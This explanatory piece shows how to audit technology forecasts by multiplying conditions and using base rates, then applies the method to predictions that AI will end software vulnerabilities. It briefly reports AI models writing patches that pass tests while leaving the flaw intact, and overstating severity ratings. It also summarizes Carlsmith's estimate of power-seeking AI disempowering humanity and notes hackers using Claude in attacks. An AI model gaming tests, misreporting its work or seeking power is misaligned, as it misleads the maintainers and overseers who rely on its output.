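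Martin Kleppmann's forecast about formal verification is still open, so its testable version, with a threshold of 20% of new commercial software by the end of 2030, makes a useful example. An auditor might reduce it to four conditions, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The numbers are only illustrative:

1. AI can cheaply write proofs about ordinary commercial software: 0.9.
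2. Companies can write and review specifications at a cost they will accept: 0.5.
3. Customers, insurers or regulators give companies a reason to pay for this: 0.4.
4. Enough companies adopt the method by the end of 2030: 0.3.

The product is 0.054, or about 5%. It would rise to 6% if the first condition were certain and to 13.5% if the third were. The product is proportional to each estimate, so making the least likely condition certain would raise it the most.

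Research may reveal little about the weakest condition, so it isn't always the best one to study. Uptake in 2030 is hard to investigate now, but a researcher could ask twenty ordinary companies to write specifications with AI help and measure how long they take. If that trial moved the second estimate to 0.2 or 0.8, the forecast would move to about 2% or 9%. Another impressive AI-written proof might raise the first estimate from 0.9 to 0.95, which would add about a third of a percentage point to the forecast.

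### Forgetting conditions

Leaving a condition out has the same effect as giving it a probability of 1. Someone who thought of only two of the five conditions in the first example would put the forecast at 0.64 instead of 0.33. Methods for finding conditions help, but they can't guarantee a complete list.

People are especially prone to this error with their own plans. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to underestimate how long their plans will take, what they will cost and what could go wrong, a tendency known as the planning fallacy. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) attributes it to the "inside view", in which people imagine the steps of their own project and pay too little attention to how similar projects turned out.

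Flyvbjerg retells a story of Kahneman's about a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years, and thought this team was slightly below average. The expert had known about those teams when making the first estimate but had not used that knowledge. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and its curriculum was hardly used.

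### Multiplying too many doubts

The opposite error comes from listing conditions too readily. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver named six stages Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6% (0.5⁶). After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two. Bettors on prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

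Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human reasoning, calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy" and identifies three mistakes behind it:

- People don't revise their views enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, and so more likely to win the fifth.
- They overlook other routes to the same result.
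- They avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so adding stages can push the answer as low as they like.

Trump's victory alone doesn't show that 2% was a bad estimate, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, because it suggests that Silver didn't account for success in the earlier stages when he estimated the later ones.

Yudkowsky advises against the method altogether. His worst example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had judged each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He added that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of people who visit a site by the share of visitors who buy, and that this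 works better than guessing the total. This defends the arithmetic well, but a business can measure each share from thousands of customers, while a forecaster usually has to guess.

#### Carlsmith's six conditions

Joe Carlsmith faced this problem when estimating the risk that AI systems seeking power would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplies six estimates, starting with a 65% chance that sufficiently capable systems will become possible and affordable:

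0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith accepts that a method like this can give too low an answer, which is falsely reassuring when estimating a danger. But he points out that using fewer steps can hide necessary conditions. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three conditions, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation, as he acknowledges, because he already knew the first answer and tried to keep his numbers consistent. With low and high estimates, the six-step version gave results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022, a year after first publishing the report, he put the risk above 10%.

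A later exercise measured how much the method can matter. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, about Carlsmith's six conditions. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, also by Carlsmith, reports that multiplying their median answers gives about 0.2%, but that they said 1% when asked for the overall probability. Part of this fivefold gap may be statistical, because the product of a group's medians doesn't generally equal the median of its members' own products. The gap also doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth.

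Counting the same doubt twice also lowers the final probability. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies a long series of estimates about AI that could transform the economy. A commenter objected that the first estimate already drew on evidence about how complicated projects go wrong, and that later steps deducted for similar failures again.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which a long list of alternative routes can make an outcome look too likely. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 65%. If each estimate should have been 3%, the correct figure is 26%.

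An auditor can reduce these errors by merging conditions that would probably hold or fail together, using probabilities as high as 0.95 or 0.98 where the evidence justifies them, and estimating the overall probability before multiplying. If the estimate and the product differ widely, at least one is wrong, and looking for the reason often reveals a forgotten condition or a doubt counted twice.

### Starting from similar cases

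The curriculum expert's second answer was an example of reference-class forecasting. It ignores the details of the new project at first and begins with the results of similar ones. Flyvbjerg describes three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects, broad enough for useful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Find out how their results were distributed.
3. Decide where the new project belongs in that distribution.

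In 2004 the UK government decided to use reference-class forecasting when appraising large transport projects. Flyvbjerg had found that the costs of such projects exceeded forecasts by an average of 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, and that forecasts had not improved in 70 years. If the forecasters had only lacked good data, their forecasts should have been too high about as often as too low. He concluded that the forecasters were too optimistic or were deliberately understating costs to win approval.

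The method is useful against self-interested forecasts because a promoter can adjust every estimate in a chain but can't change how other railway projects turned out. However, the promoter can still argue about which railways to include. Flyvbjerg also acknowledges that a suitable class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that past cases may fail to predict an outcome more extreme than any of them.

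### How accurate technology forecasts have been

The nine cases compared earlier can't supply a base rate (the share of similar forecasts that came true), because they are not a random sample. Several researchers have checked larger collections of technology forecasts. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reported a panel's ratings of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" in 1967. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, looked at what made forecasts more accurate. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, checked predictions from the 1990s about warfare in 2020. The table draws partly on Kott and Perconti's summary of the two earlier studies:

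| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% overall, but about 80% for computers and communication |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated forecasts of many technologies | The event happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about military technology | A tested system existed somewhere in the world, with partial credit | 76% on average |

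The scoring rules explain much of the difference between 14% and 76%. Fye and colleagues allowed the predicted date to be off by up to 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded only if the event happened between 2007 and 2013, so an event in 2005 counted as a miss. Forecasts that something will happen *by* a certain date should do somewhat better than these rates suggest, because early events count as successes.

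Kott and Perconti gave a forecast credit no matter how early the system appeared, and deliberately ignored how widely armies used it, because armies often don't buy new weapons until they need them. Their result therefore supports only the first claim in a transformation forecast, that the technology will work. They also removed the forecasters' caveats before scoring, and all ten of their assessors worked for the US Army. Forecasts about information technology scored 87% on average, compared with 65% for weapons, vehicles and other physical equipment.

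Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when. For a 2012 report from the same project, by Carie Mullins, the team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Vague forecasts dropped out, so we can learn little about them from the results.

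Open Philanthropy makes long-range forecasts when it awards grants, and its *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* argues that studies like these teach very little. The original forecasters seldom said how confident they were, and there is usually no simple forecasting method to compare theirs with, so nobody can tell whether they were skilful or chose easy questions.

#### A newer test with stated probabilities

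A tournament held in 2022 avoided both problems. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts gave probabilities and other numerical estimates, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual participants failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the medians did not clearly beat the formula.

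The participants underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. It reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters' median prediction for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times the real amount, and the experts' was 60 times. These are only a few questions, but they suggest that an auditor shouldn't apply the same correction for optimism to every condition. The auditor may need to raise the estimated chance that software will become capable enough and lower the chance that people will build and pay for new equipment on time.

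Adding information can make a forecast less accurate. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) compared two statistical models on 2,393 predictions of technological advances between 2005 and 2023. One used four measures of a technology's past progress, and the other added twenty facts about products on the market. The larger model was less accurate in most years, and its higher probabilities overstated how often the advances happened. An auditor who keeps adding details to a chain of preconditions runs a similar risk.

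### Combining the two estimates

Flyvbjerg describes the correction statistically: move the forecaster's best guess towards the average of the reference class, and widen the range of uncertainty towards that of the class. If *b* is the base rate and *c* is the result of the chain, a simple version is:

*p* = *b* + *k*(*c* − *b*)

The auditor chooses *k*, between 0 and 1. It should be low if the chain consists of guesses, and higher if measurements support the chain or if the past cases are a poor match. Multiplying the base rate by the chain would be a mistake. Many forecasts in the reference class failed because the same conditions were not met, so multiplying would count those failures twice.

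For the verification forecast, the four conditions gave a probability of about 5%. As a second route, the makers of coding tools might switch verification on by default, as hosting companies did with web encryption. If this route has a 4% chance of reaching the target when the first fails, the total rises to about 9%.

Fye and colleagues' rate for forecasts up to ten years ahead, 38%, is a possible base rate, but many of those forecasts predicted something less demanding than winning a fifth of a large market within five years, so an auditor might start at 20%. With *k* at 0.5, the answer is 0.20 + 0.5 × (0.09 − 0.20), or about 15%. Another auditor could reasonably choose a base rate from 10% to 38% and a *k* from 0.25 to 0.75. Those choices would give answers from 9% to 31%, and reporting that range is more honest than reporting 15% alone.

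### Dated signs to watch

New Space Economy recommends that a forecast for 2040 name measurable signs expected by 2028, 2032 and 2036, and that forecasters revise it if those signs fail to appear. An auditor can do this for each condition separately. For the verification forecast, the signs might be:

| Condition | Sign | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap proofs | AI verifies a random sample of ordinary business programs for less than the cost of testing them | End of 2027 |
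| Affordable specifications | Companies with no verification specialists write and review specifications in under a tenth of a project's time | Mid-2028 |
| A reason to pay | A large insurer or government buyer offers better terms for verified software | End of 2028 |
| Uptake | A survey finds that 5% of new commercial software comes with such a proof | End of 2028 |

A good sign is much more likely to appear if the condition is going to hold than if it isn't. Suppose an insurer or government buyer has a 60% chance of offering better terms by the end of 2028 if companies are going to have a reason to pay, and a 10% chance otherwise. The third condition started at 0.4. If the offer appears, the new estimate is:

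(0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.8

If it doesn't appear, the same calculation with 0.4 and 0.9 in place of 0.6 and 0.1 gives 0.23. The probability that all four conditions hold rises from 5% to about 11% if it appears and falls to about 3% if it doesn't.

The sign for uptake is demanding because going from 5% at the end of 2028 to 20% two years later means doubling every year. Somebody also has to run the survey. As the dates pass and observations replace guesses, the auditor can raise *k* and give the chain more weight than the base rate.

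## Will AI end software vulnerabilities?

Since late 2025, people with long experience in software security have predicted that AI will end, or nearly end, the flaws that attackers exploit. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, argued this in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2025, and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, made a narrower version of the argument in April 2026. AI has since become very good at finding flaws, so the forecast now depends mainly on how quickly people fix them and install the fixes.

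### What Easterly and Mozilla predicted

Easterly's essay *The End of Cybersecurity* argues that the United States has a software quality problem rather than a cybersecurity problem. She says most break-ins succeed because widely used products contain well-known, preventable defects, and that the security industry exists largely to make up for them. Much of the code is decades old and was too expensive to rewrite, but she expects AI to make repairs affordable. SC Media reported that she told a conference in San Diego, "I believe it will lead to the end of cybersecurity."

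Her forecast is milder than that sentence suggests. She expects an end to the market for products that compensate for bad software, which the abstract of a University of Oxford talk, *The End of Cybersecurity*, calls the "cybersecurity aftermarket". She concedes in the essay that cyberspace "will never be completely safe". SC Media reports that she expects breaches to become uncommon if people build, deploy and govern AI securely.

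Easterly's forecast also depends on institutional changes. Buyers can't tell whether software is secure, so vendors compete on price, speed and convenience. US law sets no enforceable minimum standard for software security, and courts rarely hold vendors liable for failures. In her account, AI makes the repairs affordable but vendors still need a reason to make them, so she calls on government agencies, large companies and investors to "fundamentally shift economic incentives".

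Mozilla made a more technical forecast in *The zero-days are numbered*. It wrote that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", because the defects are finite and it will soon be possible to find them all. Firefox 148 had included fixes for 22 security bugs that Mozilla's engineers found using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

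The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that the technology favours defenders, assuming they "can patch, and push those patches out to users quickly". Mozilla can do both, unlike many other software makers.

### The argument for searching first

An attacker needs only one flaw, so a defender has to deal with all of them. According to Mozilla, browser makers had long accepted that they couldn't remove every usable flaw, and tried to make attacks too expensive for most attackers. Automated tests missed many flaws that a skilled person could find by reading the code, so an attacker could spend months of expert work looking for one. If a machine can cheaply find everything an expert can, defenders can find the flaws before attackers do.

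Mozilla had found no kind of flaw that people could find but Mythos couldn't. It had also seen none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, so it doubts that better models will uncover entirely new kinds.

A simple calculation shows why Mozilla talks of finding them *all*. Suppose defenders have fixed a share *f* of a program's flaws, and an attacker finds *k* of the original flaws at random. The chance that none of them still works is *f*^*k*. For an attacker who finds ten:

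| Share of flaws fixed | Chance that the attacker has nothing to use |
|---|---|
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

Even if defenders fixed 90% of the flaws, this attacker would still get in about two times out of three. Most of the protection comes from fixing the last few percent.

Attackers don't find flaws at random, though. If they use models similar to the defenders', they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps whoever acts first. There is some evidence of such overlap. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, noticed that maintainers had sometimes released a patch before Anthropic reported the flaw, possibly because somebody else had already found it.

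Knowing that the defects are finite doesn't help us estimate how many remain. Mythos found twelve times as many flaws as Opus 4.6 had found two versions of Firefox earlier, so the count depended heavily on which model was searching. A still better model might find few more or several hundred. Mozilla also includes, in a footnote, the precondition that people must still be able to understand the code. If AI writes programs too complicated for anyone to follow, bugs could multiply at least as fast as AI finds them.

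### Rewriting the forecast

Neither Easterly nor Mozilla gives a date or a threshold. The number of known vulnerabilities would be a poor outcome measure, since better searching raises it. A better one is the number of flaws that attackers use. CISA keeps a public catalogue of these, and it had added 217 by 10 November 2026, according to Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*. That rate would give about 250 for the whole year. If "nearly ended" means a fall of nine-tenths, the forecast becomes:

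By the end of 2030, AI that finds and fixes flaws will cut yearly additions to CISA's catalogue to 25 or fewer across all software.

This is close to Easterly's claim that breaches will become uncommon. CISA's catalogue is incomplete because it can list only attacks that somebody has noticed.

Mozilla's claim needs to be tested on a smaller set of software. One version is that, in 2030, attackers will exploit at most one flaw in Firefox and Chrome combined before a fix is available. Krebs reports that Chrome alone had six such flaws in 2026 by 10 November. Google owns Chrome and updates it automatically, so these six flaws suggest that control over updates isn't enough to prevent such attacks.

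### What the surge in reports means

Between January and mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities received official numbers, over twice the total for all of 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) attributes the count to VulnCheck, which says researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI.

The number of flaws Microsoft fixed each month rose even faster, from around 100 a year earlier to more than 1,400 in October 2026, which was more than in any previous full year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). It fixed another 1,093 in November.

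A flaw reported in 2026 may have been in the code for twenty years, and reporting it is the first step towards removing it. These numbers could therefore be surging because AI is clearing an old stock of flaws, or because AI-written code is quickly adding new ones. In the first year the two can look identical, so the surge alone is not enough to conclude that software is getting worse.

Take a collection of programs with 10,000 undiscovered flaws. Developers add 1,000 a year and people find a tenth of the stock, also 1,000, so nothing changes. Then AI raises the share found each year to 40%, and developers fix everything it finds. The table compares what happens if developers go on adding 1,000 flaws a year with what happens if AI-written code raises this to 4,000:

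| Year with AI | Flaws at start, 1,000 added a year | Reports | Flaws at start, 4,000 added a year | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 7,000 | 2,800 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 5,200 | 2,080 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 3,472 | 1,389 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Long run | 2,500 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |

If old flaws are the cause, reports should start to fall within a year or two. Microsoft's drop from October to November covers too short a period to show whether that is happening. Firefox 160, released in November, still fixed almost 100 vulnerabilities, about half of them rated high severity. That is fewer than the 271 in April, but the April figure counted only what one model found in its initial search, while the November figure counts flaws from every source.

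#### Are attackers using more of them?

The share of recorded vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to Loupia's report. If the share hasn't changed and the total has doubled, attackers are using about twice as many flaws. At 1.4%, fewer than 700 of the vulnerabilities recorded in 2025 would be exploited, compared with 1,400 out of 100,000.

If AI were mostly finding flaws that no attacker would have used, the share of published flaws that attackers use should have fallen. The share for 2026 flaws may still rise, since attackers often start using a flaw long after it is published.

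The figures in CISA's catalogue are less alarming. Its 217 additions are only about 0.2% of the year's vulnerabilities. The catalogue contained 1,656 flaws when Heaton (2026) analysed it in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*. CISA began it in late 2021, so the 2026 additions are no higher than the yearly average, although large early batches of older flaws raise that average. VulnCheck keeps a longer list of exploited flaws, and the two organisations may require different proof of exploitation. It is therefore unclear whether exploitation has doubled, but there is no sign in either list that it has begun to fall.

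The best evidence for the optimists is that attackers were known to be already exploiting only two of the roughly 2,500 flaws Microsoft fixed in October and November.

### From a report to a fix

Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI, Project Glasswing, shows how much work lies between finding a flaw and fixing it. It began in April 2026 by giving selected companies and open-source projects access to Mythos for defensive work. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports the flaws to maintainers, the people who look after each project, many of them volunteers. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes gave these totals on 2 November 2026:

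| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent without outside review, so some may be false alarms.

Critics have used a much lower number of fixes than the dashboard's 629. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's finding that the programme's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, with 4,866 more reported to maintainers. That is a fix rate of about 4%, while the dashboard's figures give 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that the 629 patched flaws include the ledger's 217. The dashboard's number is the better measure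 of how many fixes maintainers have released.

Even the 12% figure understates how quickly maintainers work, because some of the reports were only days old. A message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) quotes an earlier count from the dashboard. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, or 6%. If all 629 patches released by November were for flaws reported by that date, maintainers would have fixed about 39% of those flaws after more than five months. The true share must be lower, unless Anthropic later withdrew many of the reports it had made by then.

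VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which is unfair because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. It also treats the growing number of duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Cornelißen points out that the ledger also leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

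VulnCheck has stronger evidence that this programme contributed little to the year's surge. It could attribute 442 of the 93,450 vulnerabilities published by then, or about 0.5%, to Anthropic. Attackers had exploited two of the 442.

#### The maintainers' workload

A false report can take a maintainer as long to check as a real one. The maintainers of the data-transfer tool cURL received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 they published, they found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, and they had yet to assess the other nine. In May, after hours of checking, only one of five findings that Mythos had labelled as confirmed turned out to be a vulnerability. Three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug, according to VulnCheck.

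Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, which seems inconsistent with these results. But the firms had checked only about a sixth of all findings, and Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if the maintainer already knew about it or doesn't intend to fix it. cURL is unusually well tested, so it may have fewer real flaws left to find. Severity ratings also create extra work. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

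Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It responded with a free scanner that sends reports to willing projects without human review, which removes the delay at Anthropic but moves the checking to the maintainers. In *OSS Scanner* (2026), Anthropic says the service is for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many projects are overwhelmed. Since 26 October, cURL has required reports of low and medium severity to be made in public, because of what it called an "avalanche".

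Carefully checking flaws before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen's own, much smaller service verified each of the 120 flaws it reported to 15 projects, and by its own account, maintainers have fixed 80% of them. But checking takes time, and Anthropic still has tens of thousands of findings to review.

### Getting the patch installed

Organisations often take months to install a released patch. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the credit-rating company Moody's found a median time to patch of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days for others. The Verizon median described earlier was 43 days, but it covered different organisations and flaws. The Moody's data date from February 2026, before the surge in reports, so they can't show whether the extra patches have slowed installation or AI has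 sped it up.

Attackers are often much faster. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the security company Rapid7's figure for the third quarter of 2026. In CISA's catalogue, Heaton found a median of 272 days between a flaw's publication and its confirmation as exploited, and only about 23% of flaws had a gap of a week or less. This seems to contradict Rapid7's figure, but Heaton's count includes flaws that were already old when CISA started the catalogue, and an attack may begin long before CISA confirms it.

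Both patterns weaken a forecast that relies on patches. If attackers start within a week, an organisation that takes three months to install a patch is exposed for most of that time. If attackers are still using a flaw years later, many organisations must never have installed the fix.

More patches also mean more work for the people who install them. Krebs reports that company security teams often have to test each update to make sure it doesn't break other software, and that Microsoft's huge monthly releases are straining them. Teams can reduce the load by dealing first with flaws that attackers are known to use. In October CISA's catalogue of such flaws listed only 26 from Microsoft for the year, out of more than 4,000 that the company had fixed.

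#### Devices that nobody updates

Some equipment gets patches late or never. Chris Goettl of Ivanti, which sells software for managing updates, told Krebs that 44% of the flaws exploited in 2026 were in edge devices, which connect an organisation's network to the internet, or in tools for remote access and IT management. About 40% were in operating systems, browsers and similar software, where regular patching can fix them quickly. If AI removed every flaw in the second group, more than half of the exploited flaws would remain.

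In a 2025 example from Easterly's essay, hackers from Russia's Federal Security Service broke into thousands of routers and switches on US infrastructure networks through a flaw that the owners hadn't patched. Better tools for finding flaws wouldn't have prevented this, because the flaw was already known.

Old equipment can also stay in use after its maker wants to stop supporting it. Microsoft planned to end updates for Windows 10 in October 2025 but has extended them twice, now until October 2027. A large company can afford to keep providing updates, but the maker of a cheap router may have gone out of business, and a factory owner may not want to stop production to update a machine that works.

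### Attackers with similar models

Defenders have an advantage only while their models are better than the attackers'. Anyone, including criminals, can download an open-weight model. Moody's reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems, estimates that these models trail the leading ones by four to seven months in cyber capability. The previous estimate was six to ten months, so the gap is shrinking.

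Glasswing began on 7 April 2026. If the institute's estimate applies to Mythos, attackers could have had a comparable model between August and November. By early November, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported, and Anthropic had not yet reported most of its findings. The defenders' lead was probably long enough for Mozilla, but not for many open-source projects.

States may not have to wait for open-weight models. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says that, by most assessments, China either has these capabilities already or is slightly less than a year from developing them. Attackers can also misuse defenders' models. According to Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against roughly thirty targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work.

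Moody's notes that high computing costs and restricted access still limit attackers' use of capable AI models in large automated campaigns, though it expects those barriers to be temporary. It also warns that cheaper attacks could make smaller companies worth targeting.

### Can AI write the fixes too?

Optimists reply that the delays come from human labour, and that AI will soon do this work too. It would check each report, write and test the patch, and send it to the maintainer ready to use.

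There is good evidence that large companies can already fix far more flaws than before. Microsoft went from about 100 fixes a month to more than 1,000 within a year, and it credits AI with helping it find and fix flaws. Anthropic reported in its first update on Glasswing that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. In those two cases Anthropic, which sells the model, was reporting its partners' results, but Microsoft's monthly totals are public.

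A test by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, researchers at the password-manager company 1Password, was much less encouraging. For *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, they asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious, complicated flaws. They varied the instructions and the accuracy of the information they supplied, and in some runs let the model try again after an automatic check. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't wrongly change what the program did.

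Both models had a low success rate. They often fixed only some of the affected code, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying mistake. Some patches subtly changed the program's behaviour. Mierczuk and colleagues concluded that highly automated repair was more likely to cause new problems or hide old ones than to fix the flaw.

Six difficult flaws can't represent the thousands of simpler ones, and models have improved since. The way the patches failed is still a concern, because a patch that passes its tests without removing the flaw is worse than an obvious failure. The maintainer may close the report. AI-written proofs could provide a stronger check where somebody has stated precisely what the program must do. Mierczuk and colleagues recommend keeping skilled engineers who know the code, but a shortage of such people is the problem automation was supposed to solve.

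Even if AI wrote perfect patches, organisations would have to install them. If AI could find, check and fix flaws instantly, the typical organisation in the Moody's data would still take 87 days to deal with a flaw that attackers were using. AI might help by testing updates on a copy of a company's network before installing them, but the company would have to trust it to do so, and unsupported routers would still have no updates to install.

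#### AI-written code

AI also writes a growing share of new software. It wrote 25% of new code at Google at the end of 2024, according to *AI and Secure Code Generation* (Aitel and Geer, 2025). The share has almost certainly risen since. The forecast depends on the total number of new flaws, which is determined by how much code AI writes as well as how good the code is. If AI makes half as many mistakes per line as people do but allows companies to produce four times as much code, the number of new flaws doubles.

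The same models can search new code for flaws before release, so the result isn't settled. A company that checks everything this way could add very few flaws, but someone who asks an AI for a working shop website and puts it online the same day probably won't check it at all.

### Firefox and the rest of the world's software

Mozilla decides which flaws to fix, employs the people who fix them and updates its users' browsers automatically. It also had strong reasons to act, since people trust a browser with their passwords and can easily switch to another one. Even so, Mozilla warns other teams in its post that they may have to "reprioritize everything else". Android's large fall in memory errors also happened at a company that could choose how its own developers worked.

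Fixing a flaw in an open-source library depends on many people. A researcher reports the flaw, a volunteer fixes it, hundreds of companies have to include the new version in their products, and each of their customers has to install an update. Any of them can delay the fix for everyone further along. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that experts welcome faster discovery but say repair remains the bottleneck.

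The cost of a flaw also tends to fall on someone other than the person who could have prevented it. In Lawfare, someone who led a bank's response to the computer worms of the early 2000s writes that the worms all exploited Microsoft's insecure software, and that the bank's own defences made no difference. The article cites an estimate that such worms caused more than $250 billion in losses (in 2025 dollars) between 1999 and 2004.

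Easterly's proposed change to incentives has made little visible progress. The Biden administration called for software liability in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy. In *The MAGA Case for Software Liability*, Dempsey (2025) observed that one would normally assume the idea was dead under the next president, but argued that it should survive because it would serve the new administration's goals. AI weakens the case for liability in one respect, since vendors may fix more flaws voluntarily when fixes are cheap, but it also leaves them less excuse for not fixing flaws.

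### The result of the audit

The checklist separates the conditions that Firefox meets from those that the broader forecast needs:

| Precondition | In the forecasts | Firefox | Open-source and industrial software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopts | Easterly wants agencies, companies and investors to act; Mozilla expects other teams to follow | One organisation decides | Many separate makers and users |
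| Who pays and who benefits | Easterly says incentives must change | Mozilla pays and protects its reputation | Volunteers do much of the work, and customers bear most losses |
| Shared standards | Easterly notes that no enforceable baseline exists | Hardly needed | No common rule for reports or severity ratings |
| Existing stock | Old code becomes affordable to repair | Old flaws are being cleared | Some devices will never get a patch |
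| Maintenance | Mozilla says code must stay understandable | Paid staff | Many maintainers already have too many reports |
| Liability or enforcement | Easterly says vendors face too little | Pressure from users and rivals | Little legal pressure in the United States |
| Definition of success | No date or threshold | Can count fixes and zero-days | CISA's catalogue is usable but incomplete |
| Adaptation | Easterly warns that adversaries are adopting AI too | Fast updates shorten the time attackers have | Attackers can use whatever stays unpatched |

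An auditor could reduce the broad forecast to four conditions, judging each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The numbers are rough guesses:

1. AI can find nearly all the flaws that attackers would use: 0.85.
2. Makers fix nearly all of them quickly: 0.5.
3. Users install the fixes or replace equipment that can't be fixed: 0.2.
4. New software adds few enough flaws for the improvement to last: 0.6.

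The product is about 5%. The base rate for technology forecasts up to ten years ahead was 38%, but a tenfold fall across the world's software by 2030 is far more demanding than most of those forecasts, so 10% is a more reasonable base rate. Averaging the 5% and 10% gives about 8%. Base rates from 5% to 20% would give averages from 5% to 13%.

Making the first condition certain would raise the product only to 6%, while making the third certain would raise it to about 26%. Another high count of AI-discovered flaws should therefore barely change anyone's estimate, but a large study showing that hospitals and factories had begun to install patches within days should raise it a lot.

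The browser forecast deserves a much higher probability, perhaps 40%. Mozilla and Google can already fix flaws and deliver the fixes quickly, but they may not be able to find the last few flaws before attackers do. Chrome's six zero-days in 2026 show that attackers were still finding some first.

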